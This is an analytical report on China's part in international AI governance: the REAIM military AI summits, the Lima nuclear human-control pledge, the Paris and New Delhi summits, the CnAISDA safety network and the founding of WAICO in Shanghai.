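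The United States used the REAIM summit in The Hague to present its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that it invited other states to endorse. China has not endorsed it. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the declaration as a parallel effort to the summit and pointed out that more countries had endorsed the 2024 REAIM text. China was understandably selective in The Hague, accepting a general statement from two middle powers but not a set of principles issued by its main military rival.

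### The September refusal

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, with Kenya, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the Blueprint for Action, is a detailed document of twenty paragraphs. Governments committed to further discussion of rigorous testing, national oversight and training. They encouraged legal reviews, exchanges of information and confidence-building measures, which help rivals understand each other's intentions well enough to avoid an accidental war. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports the Dutch defence minister's view that the meetings were moving from shared understanding towards action.

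About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not endorse it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) notes that India and Israel also attended without signing. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

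Chinese participants took an active part in the Seoul summit. Ma Shengkun, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), Ma told the summit that all countries, especially major powers, should use military AI prudently, respect one another's security concerns and prevent an arms race. He also wanted better risk assessment and more training for personnel. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, ran its own session on reducing the risks of military AI, with participants from the American AI company Anthropic and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS, 2024).

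Several of Ma's recommendations were close to measures in the Blueprint, which China then declined to support. At his ministry's press conference the next day, a reporter from the Chinese channel Dragon TV asked for details of China's attendance but did not bring up the Blueprint (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had gone "upon invitation" and had set out its principles, including to "uphold multilateralism", and that it would remain "open and constructive". Fox News (2024) noted that Mao did not say why China had withheld its support. The closest thing to an official reaction came from the party press, where Global Times accused foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal.

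Mao's reference to multilateralism could suggest that Beijing objected to the forum, but China had endorsed the text in The Hague, at the same forum with the same two founding hosts. Beijing might also have disliked a paragraph that names the American Political Declaration among relevant initiatives. Governments only had to "acknowledge" the declaration, though, and the paragraph also lists several UN bodies.

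### The nuclear clause and the Lima statement

Most coverage focused on nuclear weapons, as in AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). That headline overstates the Blueprint, which is a statement of principle and does not ban anything. In part of one paragraph, its supporters call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

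The United States, Britain and France had already used the wording in August 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* documents. China had made no comparable pledge. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* cites experts who said China had backed human control in UN discussions while avoiding direct official pronouncements. Some had hoped that Xi and President Joe Biden would issue a joint statement when they met in California in November 2023, but they did not. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* attributes this partly to the two governments' limited direct talks on military AI. It adds that the United States would have conceded nothing by joining such a statement, because it had already made the commitment on its own.

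Two months after the Blueprint, China did make the pledge. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024). On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) also says both men stressed that humans, "instead of AI", should control the decision.

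The Lima statement is narrower than the Blueprint, so accepting it did not contradict the September refusal. It concerns the decision to use a nuclear weapon, while the Blueprint also covers whatever is critical to informing and executing that decision. If software analyses radar and satellite data and reports an incoming attack, and a president then decides whether to retaliate, the Lima wording is satisfied because a human made the decision. Under the Blueprint, people would also have to stay in control of the analysis, if it was critical to the decision, and of the steps between the order and the launch. A government that is modernising its nuclear forces could accept the Lima sentence and still want to keep its options open on the rest.

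Other governments have treated the formulas as distinct. In resolution 80/23 of 2025, the UN General Assembly took note of the Chinese and American affirmation in one paragraph and the broader British and French one in another, quoting each. Neither formula is precise. The Arms Control Association points out that governments have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

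In Lima, Xi also made the statement jointly with Biden, as an equal, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of sixty signatories to language that three Western nuclear powers had written two years earlier. Biden was about to leave office, and Xi used the same meeting to criticise American export controls and to tell the incoming Trump administration that China was ready to work with it, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement required little of China and may have been a useful sign of goodwill.

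Beijing may also have changed its mind between September and November. RSIS credits the success of REAIM with nudging both superpowers in a positive direction. The order of events allows for this, but Washington had been trying to persuade Beijing directly for longer. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes months of Chinese resistance to nuclear talks before the Lima meeting. The difference in wording is the better explanation because anyone can check it against the texts, though no Chinese official has confirmed it. It also assumes that China objected to the nuclear clause in September, when it may have objected to something in the Blueprint's nineteen other paragraphs.

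### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026, tests that assumption. China did not endorse the summit's Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), even though the text does not mention nuclear weapons, drops the reference to the American Political Declaration and takes note of two General Assembly resolutions on military AI. A commission of experts attached to the summits had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the drafters left it out. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found this omission unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

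China's reasons may have changed between 2024 and 2026. If they did not, neither the nuclear clause nor the mention of the American declaration can have been its whole objection. The practical part, however, remained and grew. The drafters invited governments to keep audit trails, report incidents, share information on how they review weapons for legality, explore visits to one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this was voluntary, and the passages on information and visits applied only where "consistent with national security". But a military that values secrecy might still prefer to stay off a list of states that other governments can ask for such things.

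China also had less reason to worry about standing apart, because the United States declined as well. RSIS notes that this was the first REAIM document that neither country signed. Of the 85 states attending, 35 signed on the day, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists 45. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports delegates saying that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. That explains little about China, but it shows that a government can decline to sign for reasons unrelated to AI.

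### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

In both series, China signed the first text and declined the second. The Bletchley Declaration and the Call to Action were mostly statements of shared concern, while their successors dealt with how governments should test systems and what they should tell one another. Chinese representatives took part in both Seoul meetings but did not sign or explain their government's reasons. China does not appear to have lost its place in the talks as a result. Britain said it wanted to keep working with China, and France received a Chinese vice premier nine months after China declined to sign in May. If Beijing does fear exclusion, that fear is a much better explanation for its attendance than for its decisions to sign.

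However, China sometimes accepts specific wording. The Lima statement was specific about nuclear weapons, one of the most sensitive subjects. China has also resumed signing in the AI summit series, in Paris and then in New Delhi, but not in REAIM. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the Chinese government went beyond the Lima sentence on its own initiative and called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, according to the Arms Control Association. Beijing seems fairly comfortable with the principle of human control when it has written the words itself or agreed them with Washington.

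A preference for the UN doesn't explain the refusals either. The drafters of General Assembly Resolution 80/23 quoted China's commitment with approval and urged others to make similar ones. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, so China did not vote for it.

Beijing has increasingly dealt directly with the United States on the security risks of AI. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that Xi and Donald Trump could reaffirm the Lima statement and perhaps go further. Xi made a state visit that September while the UN General Assembly was in session in New York, but he went straight to Washington, as Saalman and Su point out in SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). His talks with Trump there prioritized a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

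## What did China do at the Paris summit, and what did it offer the Global South?

China sent a vice premier to the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025 and signed its statement, nine months after declining to sign in Seoul. That week, Chinese research institutions presented CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Chinese officials talked a good deal about developing countries but announced very little in Paris that those countries could use.

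France, with India as co-chair, had made the meeting larger and changed its subject. Britain had capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, while France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity, and the programme covered investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in the Global South. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Researchers who worried about losing control of advanced AI met mostly at side events.

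The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had also released its R1 model in January. R1 is an open model, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and adapt it. Its release cut the share price of Nvidia, the American chipmaker, by 17% (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Many of the other delegates in Paris were therefore discussing a Chinese product.

### The vice premier's visit

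Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, travelled as President Xi Jinping's special representative. He outranked Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who led the delegation to Bletchley. In his speech on 10 February, as summarised in Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Zhang presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and asked governments to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) also reports an invitation to the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every summer.

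On 7 February, before the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China hoped to build consensus in Paris and promote the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to CGTN's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit*. He also invited countries to the conference in Shanghai. Beijing's declared aims at this plurilateral meeting therefore included advancing a UN agreement and attracting participants to its own conference.

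Zhang met Macron on 10 February, the day of his speech. According to Xinhua, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said France would hold to its "strategic autonomy", the French term for not depending on the United States. The two governments had already issued a joint statement on AI and global governance in 2024. In 2023, by contrast, Rishi Sunak had to defend his invitation to China in the weeks before Bletchley.

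Despite Zhang's seniority, the official delegation was "quite low-key", according to a writer for Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, who attended several side events. The published summaries of Zhang's speech contain no new programme and no criticism of the United States by name.

### What the statement says

The short Paris text acknowledges existing work by the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others, then lists six priorities: making AI more accessible to reduce digital divides; making it open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation without excessive market concentration; ensuring good effects on jobs; making AI environmentally sustainable; and coordinating international governance better. A footnote in the French presidency's version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. China could therefore sign without reopening the questions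 about weapons on which it had declined to commit itself in Seoul the previous September.

Participants stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity. The main practical measure is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which will support shared digital resources, technical assistance and projects in data, computing power, talent and finance. China is not among its founding members, which the same version lists as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

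The text came closer to China's wishes on development than the Bletchley Declaration had, and said much less about safety.

| What China asked for in 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Help for developing countries | A welcome for policies that could help them | An urgent need to help them, and a platform for technical assistance |
| An AI institution within the UN framework | Nothing | No institution, but a renewed commitment to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel on AI |
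| Openness and sharing of AI | Nothing | A focus on open models, within each country's own rules |
| Equal rights to develop and use AI | Nothing | Nothing in those terms |
| An end to technological barriers and exclusive groups | Nothing | Nothing |
| Testing and assessment by level of risk | Risk-based policies and tools for safety testing | No testing plan of its own |

The Paris statement has one paragraph on safety, in which the participants commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They do not mention the thresholds for dangerous capabilities or the external evaluations that ministers had agreed to in Seoul without China. Beijing could therefore praise the Seoul summit without accepting the ministerial statement it had declined to sign. If the thresholds and evaluations had kept China from signing in Seoul, the Paris text removed that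 obstacle. Hallam reports that China's signature surprised some observers, but the text was easy for China to sign.

The participants also used some language that was less natural for Beijing, calling for AI that is "human rights based" and for global discussions to cover gender equality and human rights law. China had already accepted references to human rights at Bletchley, and neither text provided a way to check how governments applied them.

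At his ministry's press conference on 12 February, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that signing showed China's "positive attitude" towards developing and governing AI. He also said the summit "spoke highly" of China's work on a UN resolution about capacity building (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). The text of the statement does not support this, as it acknowledges General Assembly resolutions in general and praises no country for them. Guo was right that the statement lists the 2025 World AI Conference among the next milestones in AI diplomacy, which is useful publicity for Shanghai.

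### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatory countries range from 58 to 61. The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, counting the Vatican, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's list on the closing day also had 58 numbered country entries, but it included Estonia twice and left out Cambodia. It also named the UN, the OECD and several private organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Some newspapers may have reached higher totals by counting these organisations.

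The United States did not officially explain why it didn't sign, as CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) noted. CSIS reported that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the objection to diversity and inclusivity as widespread speculation. Vice President JD Vance's speech makes the explanation believable, since he told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias.

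Vance also had China in mind, though he did not name it, when he warned against subsidised technology from "authoritarian regimes". He cited surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Some of the Chinese attendees Geopolitechs describes were more surprised by his attack on European regulation, because they had assumed Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. A few saw an opening for China in Europe, but most doubted it.

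Britain's objection was nearly the opposite of the American one. A spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government agreed with much of the text, signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement. Outsiders cannot easily test the government's denial about Washington, but its security objection was consistent with Britain's approach at Bletchley.

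Chinese media used the two refusals to China's advantage. Cao's *China pursues AI to benefit all* (2025), in the state-owned China Daily, cited analysts' view that America's absence from a collective pledge gave Xi's Initiative "greater relevance". Gong's *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (2025), a commentary in the official Science and Technology Daily, contrasted China's concern for humanity with other powers' competition for leadership. It cited the Europeans as well as Vance, even though France and the EU had signed the same statement as China.

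CGTN's article on the refusals quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on a "missed opportunity". Amodei was criticising what the signatories had agreed, because he thought the summit lacked urgency about fast-moving technology. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risks, had urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. Someone who read only the Chinese coverage might conclude that everyone who took AI risks seriously had wanted the statement.

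Guo was more careful than the press. When an AFP reporter asked him about Vance and the American refusal to sign, he replied that China opposed drawing ideological lines, "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology, but he did not criticise the refusal itself.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had set up AI safety institutes, and a group of them had formed an international network. The network's ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, says it is unclear whether the organisers had kept China out or China had not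 set up an institute in time.

China produced one, of a sort, just before Paris. CnAISDA brings together eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both linked to the industry ministry

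Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses its telephone number and address. CCID, which provides services to industry associations, is unlike the other members. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that its role is either to handle coordination or to speak for industrial development among the safety specialists.

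"Safety" comes before "development" in the body's English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, with safety placed first for foreigners and development for the audience at home. The Chinese name also calls the body a "network", and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who announced it in Paris, used that word in English. It may be the better description, since Geopolitechs found only a loose grouping of institutions with no secretariat or executive body.

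The launch took place on 11 February at an official side event. *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 60 specialists took part and over 140,000 people watched online. Xue Lan, the institute's dean, said CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the Chinese side in dealings with other such institutes. He said its purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The speakers included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. Cass-Beggs said that the UN's role remained limited and that managing extreme risks depended more on coordination among the countries with the most advanced AI.

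### The six points

At the launch, CnAISDA circulated a document proposing international cooperation in six areas, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages:

1. **Governance.** The UN should be the central platform for consultation, while safety institutes lead dialogue on common risks and share good practice. The world should stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to curb dangerous models.
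2. **Misuse.** Countries should work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. **Severe risks.** Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines and set early warning thresholds for systems that could cause catastrophe or threaten human existence.
4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments should share information on safety standards, regulation and research.
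5. **Technical safeguards.** Countries should build research networks, exchange tools and set up expert panels to identify and assess risks.
6. **Capacity building.** Countries that lead in AI should help others with infrastructure, training platforms, facilities for safety testing and policy exchanges.

The third point is surprising after China's refusal in Seoul. If leading Chinese institutions could accept thresholds in February, Beijing may have refused the previous May because of who would set them. This evidence is limited, though, because CnAISDA is not the government. The Chinese version is also weaker than the English one, since it calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't use the word "thresholds".

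The first point gives both the UN and the safety institutes a role. This was a practical compromise for researchers whose government preferred the UN, since the institutes already existed and employed people who could discuss technical risks. DigiChina interpreted the new body as an attempt to join the institutes' discussions.

### Why CnAISDA does not test models

Britain's institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. It and its American counterpart test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. CnAISDA did not have this task when it began. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that CnAISDA lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and a website in Chinese.

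Asked in Paris why China had not founded an institute, Fu Ying said that many government departments, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network let them all take part and share information. Singer and colleagues give a more political explanation. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had tried to become the national institute during 2024, and a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. A body that talks to foreigners also places no new requirements on Chinese developers at a time when the leadership wants AI to stimulate growth. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing may not yet have decided how to handle AI safety.

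These explanations are compatible, but only the first comes from someone close to the organisation, and none comes from the government. Fu said CnAISDA had government support but did not say which ministry provided it. The official summaries of Zhang's speech do not mention it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out safety assessments, though these mainly concern politically sensitive content. Three members of the network, CAICT and the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories, also evaluate models, in some cases for catastrophic risks such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

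The network has since moved a little towards testing. At a closed meeting it organised in Shanghai in July 2026, its members presented safety benchmarks and methods for evaluating frontier models automatically. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, says that CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluation, but still describes it as a platform for dialogue, with the same eight members.

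The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge for AI developers that Zhipu AI had signed in Seoul, which commits companies to set out the risk levels at which they will take safety measures. Geopolitechs noticed that the organisers had added both to the website two days before the summit without announcing it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed a domestic version through an industry alliance. Baidu and Lenovo became founding members of a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI, whose 91 partners included 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

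### Fu Ying's case for open models

Fu made the fullest public argument of any Chinese participant in Paris. As a former Foreign Ministry official who leads CISS, Tsinghua's security studies centre, she could be franker than Zhang, but she did not speak for the government. She appeared at a Tony Blair Institute forum alongside Yoshua Bengio, who had just published the International AI Safety Report that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

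Fu Ying said many people in China saw two levels of AI safety risk, one from applications already in use in finance, health care and city management, and the other from future systems. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, records that she added a third concern, geopolitical interference. She accused the United States of consistently trying to block China's technological progress and of poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation. She also recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, the machines would be more likely to win.

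Fu and Bengio disagreed about open models. Bengio warned that criminals and other bad actors could misuse them. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, the article based on her speech, Fu (2025) accepted that open models carried risks but argued that outsiders could find and fix their flaws sooner. She was more worried about the opacity of some large companies' models, and said Bengio had conceded that openness made problems easier to identify.

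Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Outside inspection helps with accidental flaws but does much less to stop a user who wants to do harm with the model, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fu's position is therefore hard to reconcile with CnAISDA's own first point, that the world should be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. A government could favour open release up to some level of danger and oppose it beyond that, but neither Fu nor the document specified that level.

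### What China had offered developing countries before Paris

Chinese diplomats had done most of their work on the Global South at the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that China had introduced, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). More than 140 countries had co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Winning that many co-sponsors was a diplomatic achievement, and they far outnumbered the signatories at any AI summit.

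The resolution calls for knowledge sharing, funding and technical help to close the gap between countries with AI and those without it. The American Society of International Law notes that it also encourages a fair business environment and lower technological barriers. Those passages served developing countries' interests and also supported China's complaints about American export controls. The resolution leaves out military uses and does not oblige any particular country to provide the help it calls for.

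China followed this up at the UN in September by hosting a meeting with Zambia, where Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan. Geopolitechs reported that the president of Serbia, an Indonesian minister and representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended. The plan sets out five "visions" and ten actions, covering infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data and safety governance. It built on a capacity-building seminar that China had held in Shanghai earlier that month, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), a page published by a Chinese AI ethics institute.

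### What it offered in Paris

China presented very little of this in Paris as a new commitment. Zhang spoke of inclusiveness and shared benefits and invited people to conferences in Shanghai. Guo said afterwards that China had helped developing countries build capacity, but gave no figures or examples. In the published accounts of their remarks, neither of them offered a fund, scholarships or computing power, or set a date for delivering anything. China may have made promises in private meetings, and it made public pledges on training in 2026, but neither appears in the official record of the Paris visit.

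Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who had joined the call for tighter regulation before Bletchley, made the most specific suggestion. Asked at the CnAISDA launch how developing countries could take part in AI governance, he proposed a regular dialogue between them and the leading AI countries, and exchanges that would send their students and scholars to more advanced places to learn. He did not say who would pay or how many people would go. CnAISDA's sixth point, which urged all the leading AI countries to help, also committed no Chinese institution to a particular project.

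| Date | What China did or said | What a developing country gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Introduced the UN resolution on capacity building | An agreed text to cite, without guaranteed help |
| September 2024 | Held a seminar in Shanghai | Training for those who attended |
| September 2024 | Presented the Action Plan | A list of areas for cooperation |
| February 2025 | Zhang's speech in Paris | Invitations to events in Shanghai |
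| February 2025 | CnAISDA's document and Yao's proposal | Ideas for testing platforms and exchanges |

DeepSeek's model, which was not a government programme, was the most useful thing China had to show in Paris. Cao quotes Andy Mok of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who presented DeepSeek as an example of China providing "global public goods". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it had shown that "all countries can be part of AI", according to Gong. A strong free model is more useful to a university in Nairobi or Dhaka than another declaration. But the university would still need chips, electricity and engineers to run it, and these were among the shortages that China's Action Plan was supposed to address.

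Vance's warning about dependence applies less to a downloaded model than to a telephone network, because a user can modify R1 and run it without a connection to DeepSeek or China. But the model may still carry the political restrictions that Chinese rules impose on AI services, and a country that builds on it may come to rely on Chinese developers for the next version.

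## Does China still need other countries' AI summits now that it leads its own organisation?

When China accepted Britain's invitation to Bletchley in 2023, it had few other places to discuss AI governance with foreign governments. It now leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai that 29 states founded in July 2026. In September it set up a dialogue on AI with the United States, and the UN has created one that is open to all its members. China had already become less visible at the summits before WAICO was founded. It sent a small delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and said little that was new, but it still endorsed the declaration.

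### A quiet delegation in New Delhi

India held its AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the first summit in the series held in a developing country, and the programme dealt mainly with inclusive growth and practical uses of AI in farming, health care and finance. This should have suited Beijing, which had been asking since 2023 for developing countries to have a stronger voice.

China nevertheless kept a low profile. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from an American think tank, describes a smaller Chinese delegation than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation. He presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, called for deeper cooperation on governance and praised open-source AI. He also promoted the World AI Conference, due in Shanghai that summer,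 but did not mention WAICO, which China had proposed at the previous conference seven months earlier.

Perrigo (2026), a correspondent for TIME, went further in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, writing that China was "all but absent". This does not fit the diplomatic record, though it may fairly describe what a visitor to the summit noticed. A Chinese vice minister addressed the plenary, Foreign Ministry officials attended, and an expert from Tsinghua University had taken part in the preparatory consultations. Perrigo was also writing on 20 February, before India had published the list of countries supporting the declaration, and China is on that list.

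The comparison with Paris overstates China's retreat at New Delhi, since China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley too.

Both IAPS and Perrigo cite the summit's timing. Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit, when most Chinese officials and executives would normally be at home with their families. IAPS suggests this only as one possible reason for the low profile. The holiday explains a small delegation fairly well, but not what Chen chose to leave out of a speech.

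Relations with the host probably mattered too. Perrigo calls China India's "strategic adversary", and a more senior visitor would have lent prestige to a rival's event. According to IAPS, reports before the summit indicated that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the conversation. Chinese media treated the meeting as India's attempt to improve its standing and saw little threat in it. Commentators conceded that India was attracting AI investment but pointed to its undeveloped regulation, limited energy supply and shortage of top researchers. The organisers evicted an Indian university from the exhibition for presenting a robot dog made by China's Unitree as its own.

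Chen may not have mentioned WAICO because no country had formally announced that it would join. Recruiting for a Shanghai organisation at a summit in India might also have seemed rude. China still passed up the chance to promote WAICO to delegates from more than 100 countries, many of them in the region where it most wanted members.

### A declaration that China and the United States could both sign

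On 20 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories. By the time the summit closed, 86 countries had signed, and the total later rose to 90, including China and the United States.

On the same day that Vaishnaw gave the first figure, Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could still endorse the declaration because the declaration sets no rules. IAPS found that its language was largely aspirational, came mostly from past UN resolutions, and did not address frontier AI or its risks.

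This made the text easy for China to accept as well. Beijing had itself introduced one of the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, and it was unlikely to object to wording that UN members had already agreed to. The thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which may have kept China from signing in Seoul, were no longer under discussion. Even the companies' voluntary commitments had become milder. In Seoul, developers had promised to define which risks were intolerable and not to release models that posed them, while in New Delhi they promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages.

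The two governments' signatures therefore reveal little about their policies. Their speeches were more informative, because both were courting the same developing countries. Kratsios told them that "AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, preferably American, and presented a Tech Corps that would send technical helpers abroad. He called the United States "the only AI superpower willing and able to truly empower partner nations". China's alternative was open models and Premier Li Qiang's idea that AI is a "public good" from which developing countries can benefit. Chen repeated familiar positions and announced no new programme comparable to the American ones.

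IAPS wondered afterwards whether China would pursue its ambitions more assertively in Shanghai that summer. It did, five months later.

### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

Li Qiang had proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the same conference, China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It covers more than the capacity-building plan that China had presented at the UN in 2024, with points on digital infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and safety as well as capacity building. Although China was proposing its own organisation, the plan describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI and urges governments to set up the scientific panel and the dialogue that UN members had agreed on in the Global Digital Compact.

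The proposal had no declared members for almost a year, until representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The signing took place the day before the 2026 World AI Conference, which Xi was due to open in person for the first time, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

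According to the state news agency Xinhua's report, also published by People's Daily Online as *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The signatories are its founding members.

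These aims are broad enough to suit any of the AI summits, but WAICO has a different legal form. In Shanghai, governments signed a treaty that creates an institution with a permanent seat. States usually have to ratify such an agreement before it binds them, but signing is a first step towards a legal obligation, which no summit declaration has offered.

The agreement that China and 28 other governments signed in Shanghai also says that members will be guided by "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". This is a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy, long associated with the Belt and Road programme.

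Stan reports that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The Asian members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. The United States, where the leading American developers are based, is not a member and has tried to keep other countries out of WAICO. Judging by the regional totals, most of the G7 is also absent, so the organisation lacks the main Western economies.

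Brazil and Indonesia are useful WAICO members for Beijing because nobody can dismiss them as clients of China or opponents of the West. Brazil had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Indonesia had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul that China declined to sign. Neither government seems to have thought it had to choose between WAICO and other forums.

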